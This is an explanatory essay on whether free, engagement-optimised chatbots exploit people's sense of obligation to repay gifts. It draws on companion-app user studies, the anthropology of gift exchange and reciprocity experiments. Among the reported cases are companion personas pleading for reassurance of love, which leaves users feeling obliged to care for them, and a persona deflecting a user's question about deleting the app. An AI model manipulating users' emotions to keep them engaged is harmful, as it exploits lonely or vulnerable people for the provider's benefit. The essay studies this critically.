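# Free AI Help and the Obligation to Repay: Do Engagement-Optimised Chatbots Exploit Reciprocity?

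## What does it mean to say that a free chatbot gives its users a gift?

Chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. People use them to draft letters, study for exams and find out what a rash might be, and many also talk to them about their private lives. Most users pay nothing. Anthropologists have long observed that people who receive something for nothing tend to feel they should give something back. A newer question is whether people come to feel this way about chatbots, and whether the companies behind them profit from the feeling.

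One woman's experience with Replika shows why this question is hard to answer. The app has a free version, and its maker markets it as a friend or partner. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT, including this woman, a 50-year-old living in Slovenia. She found in the app an attentiveness that she missed in her long-term human relationship, and over time she began to have feelings for the character she talked to. During a conversation about unconditional love, she asked him whether the right thing would be for him to recommend that she delete the app. He replied that he wanted to go on vacation for a week or two. Heartbroken, she pleaded for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from the chatbot's memory.

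She may have felt indebted, since she had received a great deal of attention and, when she raised the possibility of leaving, behaved as if she had wronged a benefactor. But she may simply have been in love and afraid of losing him, or she may have believed that she had hurt him. The ending also fits badly with debt, because people who owe something cannot usually wipe their creditor's memory. Feeling bad about leaving a chatbot therefore doesn't show that a user feels she owes it anything.

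### The claim in five steps

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, come close to stating the suspicion outright. A chatbot, they suggest, may act in a way that produces a felt need to "reciprocate", and the user may then hand over data, money or other resources that ultimately benefit the company. They offer this as a possibility, drawn from what psychologists know about human relationships, and did not measure it. Spelled out, the claim needs five things to be true:

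1. Users receive free help as a gift. This fails if they regard the chatbot as they regard a drinking fountain, as something that is simply there.
2. The gift creates a felt debt. This fails if users are pleased, or even thankful, without feeling that they owe anything.
3. Users repay the debt in attention, data, money or loyalty. This fails if they hand these over for other reasons. A student who subscribes in order to send more messages is buying messages.
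4. Repaying deepens dependence. This fails if people come to rely on the chatbot through habit or plain usefulness, whether or not they are repaying anything.
5. The company has designed or trained its product to bring all this about. This fails if the effect is a by-product that nobody sought.

Evidence for a later step does not establish an earlier one. People who merely found a chatbot useful would also have long conversations with it, disclose intimate details and pay for subscriptions. To support the claim, a study would have to show that people the chatbot helped more gave more back, and that they did so because they felt indebted. Evidence about design has to come from the company's conduct. Earp and colleagues point out that providers have an incentive to encourage frequent and prolonged use, which is a good reason to look for such designs but does not establish that any particular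 company built one.

### Gifts, debts and feelings that resemble them

A *gift* here is something that one party hands over without an agreed price, whether or not anyone expects a return. A neighbour who brings soup to a sick man has given him a gift, even if she expects to hear from him when she falls ill herself. The definition omits generosity because the French sociologist Marcel Mauss argued that gifts carry obligations to give, to accept and to repay. *Commodity exchange* is a trade on agreed terms that leaves neither side owing anything once it is complete. Someone who buys a loaf of bread, for example, has no obligation to return to the bakery.

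A free chatbot falls between a gift and a commodity exchange. The user agrees to no price but does accept terms of service, which may let the company use what the user types. Earp and colleagues note that some providers say they do not train on or sell user data, or let users opt out, while others offer less control. A user who has read the terms and thinks of data as the price is already close to commodity exchange, while one who has not may experience the same service as a gift.

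The *norm of reciprocity* is the social rule that people should help, and not harm, those who have helped them. If a colleague covers a nurse's shift, the rest of the ward will expect her to cover one of his. The rule is about conduct, but two different feelings can accompany it. *Indebtedness* is the uncomfortable feeling of owing a return, as when someone has eaten three dinners at a friend's house and never invited the friend back. *Gratitude* is a warm feeling toward a benefactor, and it can occur without any sense of debt, as when a stranger hands in a lost wallet and leaves no name.

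Chatbot users do report gratitude. Manoli and colleagues also surveyed 202 people, half of them ChatGPT users and half Replika users, who had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Of the six emotions in the results, gratitude had the highest average rating in both groups, at 6.74 for ChatGPT and 7.80 for Replika. The ratings for love differed far more, at 2.44 and 6.61. So people can be nearly as thankful to a tool they do not love as to a companion they do. The other four emotions were respect, shame, fear and uneasiness. Because the results did not include indebtedness, the high scores for gratitude do not test the second step of the claim.

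Individual testimony can be just as ambiguous. The Boston Globe (2025) described a ChatGPT user named DiNello who dictated a message to the chatbot from her bed, saying that she felt alone and that nobody wanted her anywhere. She said it offered empathy and validation without judging her or asking for anything in return, and that it felt as though "something magical" had come into her life. People describe generous gifts this way, but they also describe the relief of getting help without obligation this way. If DiNello meant the latter, the appeal was that she had nothing to repay.

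*Duty of care* here means the feeling that one must look after someone who seems to need it, whether or not one has received anything from them. A passer-by who stops for a lost child feels it, and some users of companion apps apparently do too. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that one participant's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love, and that participants felt obligated to care for companions that made such pleas. This feeling is easy to confuse with indebtedness because both make leaving feel wrong. But indebtedness requires a benefit already received, while a plea for comfort could create a duty of care in someone who has only just downloaded the app.

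*Dependence* is reliance that is hard to give up because the benefit is valuable to the person and the alternatives are few, expensive or neglected. Frequency of use is a poor measure of dependence, since a programmer may consult a chatbot all day and switch to a competitor's tomorrow without regret. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studies teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots and looks at what the chatbot displaces. One user described being on the system almost every day "while giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people". *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a less visible form, in which people turn to a companion to interpret their own feelings and other people's behaviour, and sometimes reveal in conversation that they doubt their own judgment. In both accounts, users can be dependent without feeling indebted.

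*Engagement optimisation* is choosing or training a product's behaviour to increase measures of use, such as replies, session length or return visits. A company does this if it tests two farewell messages and keeps the one that more users answer. That message might work through guilt, flattery or curiosity, and a company that looks only at the number of replies may not know which.

### The persona and the provider

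The phrase "the chatbot gives" conflates two parties. The user talks to a *persona*, the character that the chatbot presents, often with its own name and manner. The *provider* is the company that builds and runs the chatbot, pays for the computing and earns any money it brings in.

Earp and colleagues compare this arrangement to parents paying a nanny to look after their child, who owes nothing to anyone. An important difference is that caring parents want the child to do well for the child's own sake, and would prepare the child if they had to let the nanny go. A provider has no such built-in concern for the user, yet it decides how friendly or flirtatious the persona is, what access costs, and whether the persona continues to exist.

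When a software update stopped Replika from returning sexual advances, some users reported that the change had harmed them. Others said that it had harmed their companion, a complaint that makes sense only if the company and the companion are separate parties and the company has injured the companion. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of discussions in five Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, found that people who had lost a companion also separated it from the infrastructure that ran it.

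If users feel a debt, they are likely to feel it toward the persona, but whatever they give in return goes to the provider. A man who repays his neighbour's soup with a cake benefits the neighbour, but a user cannot benefit a persona this way if, as Earp and colleagues assume, current systems have no feelings or welfare. They also see a dilemma. Constant reminders of the commercial arrangement may leave users disappointed that their companion does not really care about them, but without reminders, users may disclose more to something they believe is on their side.

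A chatbot usually has a provider separate from its persona, but some people run openly available models on their own computers, where no company collects their conversations or can suddenly change the character. Someone who felt indebted to such a chatbot would have no provider to repay, so the fifth step of the claim would mostly not apply.

### Assistants, companions and the number of people involved

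An assistant is a chatbot for tasks. A companion chatbot is one that a company offers, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant. The definition includes how people use a chatbot because this can differ from how the company labels it. In interviews by Manoli and colleagues, 13 of 15 ChatGPT users approached it mainly as a productivity tool, and 14 of 15 Replika users came mainly for companionship. Yet about a third of the ChatGPT users had also found emotional support in it, including a man who first asked about his son's chronic illness and later confided in it. About half of the Replika users also used their companions for practical tasks such as help with writing. These were unusually committed users, so the proportions should not be applied to the general public, but the interviews do show that one person can use the same product as both an assistant and a companion.

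OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users.

Fewer young people use AI for companionship than for information, but many do. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In most countries, the most common rating for the companionship was medium. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but the survey cannot establish whether lonely people seek out AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something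 else explains both. A medium rating does not suggest deep attachment, so the heartbroken Replika user should not be treated as typical of the 33% who had used AI as a companion.

### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for why people keep going back to a chatbot and why some feel bad about stopping. More than one may be true, since lonely and busy users may return for different reasons, but each leads to different expectations.

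People may feel that they owe the machine. If so, we would expect them to give back more when they have had more help, and to find it unpleasant when they can't repay. The five-step claim depends on people feeling this debt to the machine.

Users may instead like the chatbot because they owe it nothing. A 32-year-old manager told Manoli and colleagues that ChatGPT helped when he was too embarrassed to admit at work that he did not know something. Another user remarked that no human would tolerate someone asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day. If this is why people like it, they could grow more dependent on it because they feel no debt, and a chatbot that reminded them of all it had done for them would drive them away.

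A third possibility is that people feel responsible for a chatbot because it seems needy. If so, expressions of sadness or insecurity should keep them using it even when it has done little for them. The woman in Slovenia may be an example, since she asked forgiveness for a hurtful suggestion, not for failing to return a favour.

Or a free chatbot may be an ordinary product with no price. One ChatGPT user of 34 described it as a more advanced and specialised version of Google. People with this attitude can be expected to switch readily to a better product, while the provider earns money as other free services do, from advertising, data and paid upgrades. This is the simplest of the four answers. It explains why people keep using something useful and free without needing a theory of the gift, but it doesn't explain as easily why anyone would beg an app for forgiveness.

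## What did anthropologists find about gifts, debt and kinship?

The claim that free help leaves people owing something draws on an idea that anthropologists took largely from one essay, Marcel Mauss's *The Gift* (1925). Mauss asked why people in so many societies return presents when, in theory, nobody has to give or repay them. He opened with the Hávamál, an Old Norse poem that advises friends to exchange presents and observes that misers fear gifts. He then compared other people's reports from Polynesia, Melanesia and the north-west coast of North America with ancient systems of law. According to The Memory Bank's *Marcel Mauss*, he did no fieldwork apart from a very brief stay in Morocco, and he offered the essay as a provisional part of a larger study, which never appeared.

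### Giving, receiving and returning

In the essay, people mostly exchange gifts on behalf of groups. Clans and families, acting through their chiefs, exchanged feasts, dances, military help and marriage partners as well as goods. Mauss thought these exchanges were compulsory even though they looked voluntary, because a group that refused to take part risked war. He identified three obligations: to give, to receive and to return. His fullest example was the potlatch, a feast at which chiefs of the Kwakiutl, Haida and neighbouring peoples gave away or destroyed large amounts of property in front of their rivals.

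A chief had to give in order to keep his rank, and he could not leave anyone out. Mauss retold a Tsimshian myth about a chief's grandson, Little Otter, who went fishing in the form of an animal. The grandfather served the catch to his fellow chiefs and asked them to spare the boy if they met him at sea, but he forgot to invite one chief. Men from that chief's tribe later met Little Otter with a seal in his mouth and killed him, not knowing who he was. According to the myth, this is why people hold a great feast when a chief's son receives his name. The guests recognise the child's standing by coming and eating.

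Guests also had to accept what the host offered. A chief who turned down a gift showed that he was afraid he could not repay it. Only a man whose rank was already secure could refuse, and he then had to give a feast of his own. The same worry occurs in ordinary life. In *The Imperfect Promise of The Gift*, Fourcade (2020) mentions a student whose mother declined certain dinner invitations because "then you would have to return them".

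People usually repaid a potlatch gift with a larger one. Mauss reported interest of 30 to 100 per cent a year. In one of his examples, a man who received a blanket from his chief for a service gave back two at the next marriage in the chief's family. A chief who could not return enough lost face. Mauss generalised this into a theory of power, in which anyone who accepts a gift and gives nothing back becomes the giver's client or servant.

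Mauss's choice of examples may have led him to expect rivalry everywhere. Vandenberghe (2024), in *Marcel Mauss, MAUSS and Maussology*, notes that Mauss's essay deals mainly with ceremonial gifts and hardly covers charity or modern forms of solidarity. A theory based on chiefs competing in public may not fit everyday help, such as a neighbour lending a ladder.

### The Maori *hau*

Rank gives a chief a reason to repay, but Mauss also wanted to know why the object itself seemed to compel a return. He found an answer in a statement that Tamati Ranaipiri, a Maori authority, had made to the ethnographer Elsdon Best. Suppose, Ranaipiri said, you give me a valued article without setting a price on it. I give it to a third person, who later gives me something in return. I must give that second article to you, because it is the *hau*, or spirit, of the first. If I kept it, I might come to serious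 harm or even die. Mauss concluded that a gift still contains something of the giver, so the receiver has to return it or its equivalent.

The presence of a third person puzzled Mauss. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins built his own interpretation around it in *Stone Age Economics* (1972). He argued that if Ranaipiri had only meant that people must repay gifts, an example with two people would have been enough. The third person is there so that the second can gain something by passing the gift on. Sahlins therefore took *hau* to mean something like the yield of a gift, and the rule to be that nobody should profit privately from what another person gave. On Mauss's reading, the wrong is to accept a gift and return nothing, while on Sahlins's it is to keep what one gains from the gift.

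Both men were interpreting a few translated sentences from a single informant. The statement is good evidence that some Maori people thought about gifts this way, but it cannot show that people everywhere feel a giver's presence in what they receive.

### The kula ring

Bronisław Malinowski, a Polish-born anthropologist, had lived among the people he described. Hann and James note in *Argonauts Revisited* that Mauss drew on his *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922) almost immediately. It describes the kula, in which people of the Trobriand Islands and other islands off eastern New Guinea exchanged two kinds of shell ornament. Armshells travelled around the ring of islands in one direction and long red necklaces in the other. People prized both but seldom wore them. Malinowski estimated that nine armshells in ten were too small even for a child's arm. Each good piece had a name and a history,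 and a man gained renown from having held it for a while.

Malinowski explained the rules through an imaginary man of average standing in the village of Sinaketa. This man has a handful of partners, where a chief might have hundreds, and the partnerships last for life. Partners to the north and east give him armshells, and partners to the south and west give him necklaces. Suppose a northern partner gives him a fine armshell as an opening gift. The giver may say outright that he expects a big necklace in due time, but the two men do not bargain. The man from Sinaketa has to wait, perhaps a year, until a southern partner gives him a necklace of comparable worth, which he then gives to the northerner. This closing gift settles the exchange, but the partnership goes on. Meanwhile, he passes the armshell south as an opening gift to someone else, because people would call him mean if he kept it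 for more than a year or two.

If he has received no suitable necklace by the time his northern partner visits, he can offer a lesser gift, which postpones the debt without settling it. If he has a suitable necklace and holds it back, custom allows the partner to seize it. Malinowski expected the resulting quarrel to be half real and half theatrical. A return gift that was too small could provoke insults or hostile magic. Mauss conceded that he did not know whether a defaulter faced any further penalty, such as losing his place among the chiefs.

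A man also had practical reasons not to cheat. His overseas partner was his host and protector in a place where he feared sorcery and where the inhabitants might once have attacked him. The islanders had a separate word, *gimwali*, for ordinary trade in useful goods, which involved hard bargaining and no lasting partnership. If a man behaved meanly in the kula, they said he was conducting it like *gimwali*.

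Scholars are still revising Malinowski's account. *The Spirits of the Kula in the Trobriand Islands* draws on recent conversations with the paramount chief at Omarakana and treats kula spells as a kind of sacrificial gift, whereas Malinowski separated magic from religion. If this is correct, spirits as well as men may give and receive in the kula, and Mauss based his best-documented case on an incomplete description.

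### Kin, neighbours and strangers

Kula partners expected a return of equal worth, but parents who feed a small child do not keep track of what the child owes them. Sahlins placed such exchanges on a spectrum. At one end is *generalised reciprocity*, in which people help without fixing the amount or date of any return, and go on helping even if none comes. In the middle is *balanced reciprocity*, in which the receiver must return something of similar worth within a limited time, or the relationship suffers. At the other end is *negative reciprocity*, in which each side tries to get something for nothing by hard bargaining, trickery or theft.

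He proposed that people's place on the line depends largely on how closely they are related. They share freely within the household and among near kin, expect fair returns from others in the village or tribe, and try to get the better of outsiders. A man might feed his brother for a year, trade honestly with someone in the next valley and cheat a foreigner, all without breaking his society's rules.

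Kinship distance cannot be the whole explanation, though. Kula partners often came from tribes with different languages, yet they trusted each other with valuables for months at a time. Sahlins recognised that gifts can create friendships as well as result from them. A gift may therefore be an attempt to bring a stranger closer, and whether it succeeds depends on whether he accepts the relationship along with the object.

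Scholars also dispute whether generalised reciprocity is reciprocity at all. Pickles, in *Transfers* (2020), reports that the economist Frederic Pryor classed it as a series of one-way transfers, because the two sides never reach a formal balance. The anthropologist James Woodburn made a similar argument about the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. A hunter who killed a large animal had to share the meat, and those who ate it owed him nothing, because they considered themselves entitled to it. Calling such sharing reciprocity assumes a debt that the people involved may not recognise.

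Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian economic historian, wanted to know what sustains exchange without a market. In *The Great Transformation* (1944) he took an example from Malinowski, the Trobriand man who sends the best of his harvest to his sister's household. The man gets little material return, but his reputation improves if he does it well and suffers if he is lazy. He gives the food because of what a brother owes a sister, and no price determines how much he grows. Polanyi used the term *embeddedness* for economic dealings governed in this way by kinship, religion or politics. He thought nineteenth-century Europe had broken with it by treating labour and land as things for sale, so that a person's living came to depend on finding a buyer.

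Market societies may differ less from societies without large markets than Karl Polanyi supposed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1985 that business people also rely heavily on personal ties and reputation, and that Polanyi's followers underestimated how much people calculated in societies without large markets. For example, a shopkeeper who lets a regular customer pay next week is both doing business and doing a favour.

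Chris Gregory drew this contrast more formally in *Gifts and Commodities* (1982), a study of Papua New Guinea. In commodity exchange, independent people trade things they can part with completely, and the trade establishes what one thing is worth in terms of another. Gift exchange establishes a relationship between people who depend on one another, and the things they give remain connected to the giver. A grandmother's ring is still thought of as hers when her granddaughter wears it, while a ring bought from a jeweller has no such tie to the jeweller. Objects can change category, as when someone buys a pig for cash and presents it at a wedding. Gregory also found that gift exchange flourished in Papua New Guinea under colonial rule even as trade grew, so commerce does not simply drive out gifts.

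### Why the return has to wait

The kula giver could announce that he expected a necklace, but in many other settings saying so would spoil the gift. Bourdieu, a French sociologist who had studied villages in the Kabylia region of Algeria, addressed this problem by disagreeing with the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Lévi-Strauss saw exchange as the basic fact, and giving, receiving and returning as only the parts into which social life divided it. Bourdieu objected that this is how exchange looks to someone who already knows the outcome. The giver does not know whether a return will come. He cannot take back what he has done, and he may wait for months wondering whether the other person is ungrateful or just choosing a good moment.

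The waiting also lets both people think of the gift as generous. If a guest brings a bottle of wine and the host at once hands him an identical bottle, the host has in effect refused the gift. If the host brings something different to the guest's house in the spring, he has accepted it, even if the two presents cost the same. Everyone knows that an exchange is going on but prefers not to know it. In a passage that Fourcade quotes, Bourdieu called this "common misrecognition" and described it as a lie that people tell themselves. Fourcade adds that both sides have to avoid a return that matches the gift too exactly, which would turn it into trade, or one that is far too large or too small, which would put one of them above the other.

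The theory is hard to test, because someone who says they expected nothing in return can always be described as misrecognising their own motives. It would be better evidence if people who deny expecting a return were still offended when none came, as many are over unanswered invitations. Both parties must also share the pretence. If only one knows that an exchange is taking place, the other has been misled, which becomes important in Fourcade's work with Daniel Kluttz on free digital services.

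### A felt duty and an enforceable debt

Mauss wrote of an obligation to return gifts as if it were the same everywhere. The French anthropologist Alain Testart, in a chapter of James and Allen's *Marcel Mauss* (1998), called this "manifestly false". His example was a franc he had recently given to a man begging in the street. They were unlikely to meet again, and Testart thought that if they did, the man would probably ask for another franc. He then compared six cases by what happens to a receiver who returns nothing.

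| What the receiver got | What happens if nothing comes back | Can the giver force a return? |
|---|---|---|
| A coin, while begging | Nothing | No |
| Dinner at a colleague's house | The guest feels uneasy | No |
| Gifts at a potlatch, as a chief | The chief loses prestige and perhaps his position | No |
| A kula valuable | The giver may seize a matching valuable | Yes, but he may take nothing else |
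| A loan in modern France | The creditor can have the debtor's property seized | Yes |
| A loan in some precolonial societies of the lower Congo | The creditor may take the debtor as a pawn, and eventually as a slave | Yes, even from the debtor's own person |

Testart distinguished the potlatch from the kula by whether repayment could be enforced. A potlatch guest may feel a strong duty to repay, but his host has no right to make him do it. Testart reserved the word "gift" for transfers of this kind. He considered the kula a limited form of credit, since a man who was owed a necklace could seize it but could not take yams instead. On the broader definition, which requires only that nobody agrees a price, a kula valuable is still a gift. The choice of definition matters less than whether a person who feels he ought to repay can decide not to, or has a creditor who can seize his belongings.

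The potlatch was less strict than Mauss believed. Testart quotes the ethnographer Edward Curtis, who reported that a chief never got back as much as he gave, because many recipients died before repaying him and others were too poor to repay. Heirs could refuse to honour a dead man's debts. A guest who complained of receiving less than he had once given lost prestige for his greed. Mauss also said that men who failed to reciprocate became slaves for debt, but Testart found no evidence of this in the northern part of the coast, where the potlatch was practised.

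A felt duty still matters. Testart saw no reason to think that Kwakiutl chiefs honoured their obligations less often than business people pay their debts. Shame can enforce an obligation as effectively as a bailiff, but only if the person cares what others think. Poor guests at a potlatch had no rank to lose, and Testart doubted that they felt obliged at all.

### Gifts that must create no tie

People disagree about how charity affects its recipient. Fourcade, following the anthropologist Mary Douglas, writes that it humiliates him because he takes on a moral debt he can never repay. Testart's beggar apparently felt neither humiliated nor indebted. In parts of India, some religious practices centre on gifts that must not bring a return.

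Jonathan Parry described one of these in *The Gift, the Indian Gift and the "Indian Gift"* (1986), based on research among priests in the Hindu holy city of Benares. Pilgrims and mourners there give *dan*, a religious gift, and believe that their sins pass with it to the priest who accepts it. He ought to pass the sins on with gifts of his own, but he can seldom afford to. Parry's donors would have agreed with Mauss that a gift contains something of the giver, but they drew the opposite conclusion, that it must never come back.

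He also argued that the ideal of the pure gift tends to develop in societies with extensive trade and in religions that promise rewards after death. Once people have a separate sphere for buying and selling, they can begin to think that giving should be free of self-interest. If he is right, the belief that a real gift carries no obligation is partly a product of the market.

James Laidlaw's *A Free Gift Makes No Friends* (2000) describes an even more thorough attempt to prevent gifts from creating ties. Monks and nuns of Jainism, an Indian religion, give up their possessions and depend on lay households for food. They arrive unannounced, take a little from each of several houses and mix it together. They must not accept food that a family has cooked specially for them, and they do not thank the giver. No household can therefore say that it fed a particular nun, and she has no host to feel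 grateful to. Givers hope for religious merit, so they may not be wholly disinterested, but the merit does not come from the nun, and she owes them nothing.

Whether such a gift is free depends on what counts as a return. The philosopher Jacques Derrida, whose argument Tim Jenkins explains in another chapter of James and Allen, set the strictest standard. He argued that the receiver makes a kind of return just by recognising the gift as a gift, and that the giver's satisfaction with herself is also a return. By this standard, nobody has ever knowingly given a free gift. The argument is a useful warning against looking only for material repayment, but it is no help in telling a donation from a loan, a difference that matters to someone short of money.

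The sociologist Dave Elder-Vass held that free gifts exist and are common. In *Free Gifts and Positional Gifts* (2015), he argued that scholars influenced by Mauss look for a hidden exchange behind every act of giving, and that a model based on ceremonial exchange fits modern societies poorly. Blood donation is the standard example of a free gift. The donor and the patient usually never learn each other's names, and the patient has no way to repay the donor.

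A great deal of wealth moves without a matching payment. Pickles cites an estimate by Pryor that transfers within families amounted to 39 per cent of national income in the United States in 1970, and a figure of 11 per cent of national income for inheritance in France. These figures don't measure whether recipients feel indebted, as people whose parents paid for university may. Pickles also notes that people argue over whether one transfer is a return for another. A gambler who has lost heavily may demand something back from the winner, even though the winner owes him nothing under the rules.

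Mauss hoped to apply his theory to modern politics. He saw social insurance as a return to the morality of the gift, with employers and the state acknowledging what they owed to workers. Douglas, in her foreword to the English edition of *The Gift*, judged this part of his argument very weak. She wrote that elected bodies vote for such benefits and fund them from taxes, and that recipients do not enter a contest of honour with anyone. A pensioner may be glad of the money without feeling obliged to repay a particular taxpayer.

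### Sharing, exchange and hierarchy

The anthropologist David Graeber thought much of the confusion came from using one word, reciprocity, for several kinds of conduct. In *Debt* (2011) he distinguished three principles that people in every society use at different times. He called the first "baseline communism", in which people contribute what they can and take what they need. When someone repairing a pipe asks a workmate for a wrench, the workmate does not ask what he will get for it. Neither keeps an account, partly because both assume they will go on helping each other.

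In exchange relationships, by contrast, people keep a rough account, and either side can end the relationship by settling it. Neighbours who trade favours may avoid this by returning slightly more or slightly less than they received. Under hierarchy, there is no account to settle because the parties are not equals, and custom decides what each must give. If a village gives the king a present one year, he may expect the same every year afterwards.

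Graeber illustrated the difference with a story from the Danish explorer Peter Freuchen, who came home empty-handed from a walrus hunt in Greenland and found that a successful hunter had left him several hundred pounds of meat. When Freuchen thanked him, the man objected. He said that people there helped one another because they were human and did not like to be thanked for it, since gifts make slaves just as whips make dogs. He refused the thanks because they would have turned shared meat into a favour that Freuchen had to repay.

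Graeber's scheme explains feeding children and sharing meat better than a universal obligation to repay does. It is less helpful when the two sides see the same act differently. Freuchen thought the hunter had given him a gift, but the hunter thought he had done nothing unusual. A person can feel indebted to someone who isn't keeping track of what is owed, or fail to notice that someone is.

### When does a gift bind its receiver?

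A gift can bind only someone who regards it as a favour. People who consider the help theirs by right, as the Hadza did with meat, have nothing to repay. Where people do see it as a favour, four conditions make it more likely that they will feel bound and act on the feeling:

1. The receiver knows who the giver is. Jain nuns mix their food so that it comes from nobody in particular, and a patient cannot repay an unknown blood donor. People sometimes respond to an anonymous kindness by helping another stranger, as Fourcade notes, but the original giver then has no hold over them.

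2. The receiver can make a return that the giver is able to accept. The kula had a set form of repayment, and even a substitute for those who were not ready. A receiver who has no means of repaying may feel humiliated, or may stop thinking about repayment altogether, as the poorer guests at a potlatch seem to have done.

3. The two expect to go on dealing with each other. A kula partnership lasted for life, and a man who defaulted put at risk his host and protector overseas. Testart and the beggar did not expect to meet again.

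4. Other people are watching, or the giver can impose a penalty. A chief who failed to match a feast did so in front of his rivals and his own followers, and a kula partner could carry off the necklace he was owed. This condition is not necessary for the feeling of debt, since a dinner guest may feel uneasy when nobody else knows that he has never returned the invitation. But he can put off inviting his host for years, and probably nothing will happen to him.

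## Do people feel they owe a machine that has helped them?

Kula traders and potlatch guests repaid gifts in front of people who could shame or punish them if they did not. Psychologists and economists have since tested whether people repay small favours when there is little of that pressure, and in the 1990s some of them began to replace the giver with a machine. Experimenters can count what people give back and ask them what they feel. The two measures may disagree, because people can follow the norm of reciprocity out of politeness or habit without feeling indebted.

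### How people repay other people

The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner gave the norm of reciprocity its standard formulation in 1960. He suspected that every society had some version of it, although he did not think it applied fully to those who cannot repay, such as small children. He also thought that people owe more for the same help if they badly needed it, if the giver had little to spare, and if the giver acted freely and without hope of gain.

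In 1971 the psychologist Dennis Regan tested the norm with a soft drink. Each male student took part alongside another student, who was secretly working for Regan. In some sessions, the accomplice went out during a break and came back with two drinks, one for the student. In others, the experimenter supplied the drinks, or nobody did. The accomplice later asked the student to buy raffle tickets. Students who had received a drink from him bought the most, about twice as many as those who had received nothing. Regan had also made the accomplice seem pleasant to some students and unpleasant to others, but this had only a weak effect on sales. He concluded that the students bought tickets because they felt pressure to repay the accomplice, not because they liked him.

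The economist Armin Falk found the same tendency outside the laboratory. For an experiment he published in 2007, a charity sent about 10,000 letters asking people in Switzerland to help street children in Bangladesh. A third of the letters contained no gift, a third contained one postcard with a child's drawing, and a third contained four. About 12 per cent of people donated after receiving no gift, 14 per cent after one card and 21 per cent after four. People could have kept the cards and sent nothing without their neighbours finding out. But the cards may have worked partly by making the children seem more real, so repayment may not explain the whole increase.

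In a 2006 paper, Uri Gneezy and John List tested how long the effect lasts. They hired students to enter library records into a computer for six hours at 12 dollars an hour, then told some of them on arrival that they would get 20 dollars instead. The better-paid students entered about a quarter more books than the others in the first 90 minutes, but after that the two groups worked at much the same rate. Door-to-door fundraisers who received a similar surprise collected more money than their colleagues before lunch, but no more afterwards. Both experiments were small, with fewer than 20 people in the library one. Still, the pattern makes sense if people soon come to see a generous wage as normal. A free chatbot that someone uses every morning might stop feeling like a gift in the same way.

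### What makes help feel like a debt

Since the 1960s, psychologists have focused on three factors that affect how strongly people react to a favour: how much the giver seemed to intend it, how much the giver gave up, and how much the receiver valued it. In 1968 Abraham Tesser and colleagues varied all three in written stories and found that each increased the gratitude readers expected to feel. But they counted indebtedness as part of gratitude, so their results could not show which feeling each factor produced.

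Later experiments separated gratitude from indebtedness. In one, 300 American adults imagined that they had missed the last bus home and that a colleague offered them a lift. When the lift was more trouble for her, they expected to feel more indebted and more obliged to do something for her, but no more grateful. In another, participants read about a busy colleague who stayed late to help a newcomer, either because he had volunteered or because the manager had told him to. They were more grateful to the volunteer and keener to work with him again, but felt about equally indebted in both cases. The researchers also asked 145 people about favours they had really received. With both feelings taken into account, only indebtedness predicted whether people thought they had to repay.

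On this evidence, gratitude draws people toward a benefactor, while indebtedness makes them want to even things up. Indebtedness depends most on what the giver gave up, and gratitude on the giver's good will. The division is not perfect, since Jo-Ann Tsang found in 2007 that gratitude predicted how much people gave back better than indebtedness did. Most of the experiments that separate the two feelings also rely on imagined favours. Philip Watkins and colleagues reported in 2006 that readers of such scenarios felt more indebted, but less grateful, toward a giver who hoped to get something back.

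The three factors suggest what to expect from a chatbot. The scores below are judgements about typical cases and not measurements.

| | Apparent intention to help | Cost to the giver | Value to the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour drives someone to hospital at night | High, since she could have refused | High, in time and sleep | High |
| A shop offers a cube of cheese to taste | Mixed, since the shop hopes for a sale | Low | Low |
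| A chatbot explains a letter from the tax office | Unclear, since its wording is friendly but it answers everyone | Very low for each answer, and invisible to the user | Often high |

A chatbot's answer can be about as valuable to the user as the drive to hospital, but what the helper gives up is closer to the cheese. If people feel indebted mainly because of what a helper gives up, users should be pleased and perhaps grateful but feel little debt. This would fit the high gratitude ratings that heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika gave in the survey by Manoli and colleagues. A chatbot could then make users feel more indebted if its answers seemed to take effort, or if it seemed to be giving something up for them.

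### Favours for a desktop computer

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues at Stanford University proposed the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, which holds that people apply social rules to a computer that uses language or fills a human role, even though they know it is not a person. In an early test, a computer taught experienced users some facts, tested them and then displayed a favourable assessment of its own teaching. Users who rated the teaching on the same computer gave it higher marks than users who rated it on another computer across the room or on paper. The first group seemed reluctant to be rude to the computer directly, although they denied this.

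Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, applied the same approach to favours. They randomly assigned 76 people to four groups. Each person first used a computer to find information for a task. For half of them the search produced very useful results, and for the other half mediocre ones. Everyone could then help a computer by comparing colours on the screen, supposedly so that it could build a palette that matched human perception. They could do as many or as few comparisons as they liked. Half of the people with each kind of result did this on the computer they had already used, and the rest moved to an identical one.

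People who had received useful results did an average of 11.0 comparisons if they stayed at the same computer and 5.9 if they moved. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task (104 seconds compared with 60) and got more comparisons right. The gap between staying and moving depended on how useful the first search had been, so the move itself doesn't explain it. People who stayed with an unhelpful computer made more mistakes than those who moved away from one, which Fogg and Nass interpreted as retaliation.

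The second computer makes this experiment valuable. Both groups had received the same help, so a good mood from finishing the first task should have carried over to either machine. But the people who stayed with the first computer also reported feeling happier. They may have enjoyed the colour task more or taken more interest in improving a computer that had already proved useful, and neither would require a sense of debt.

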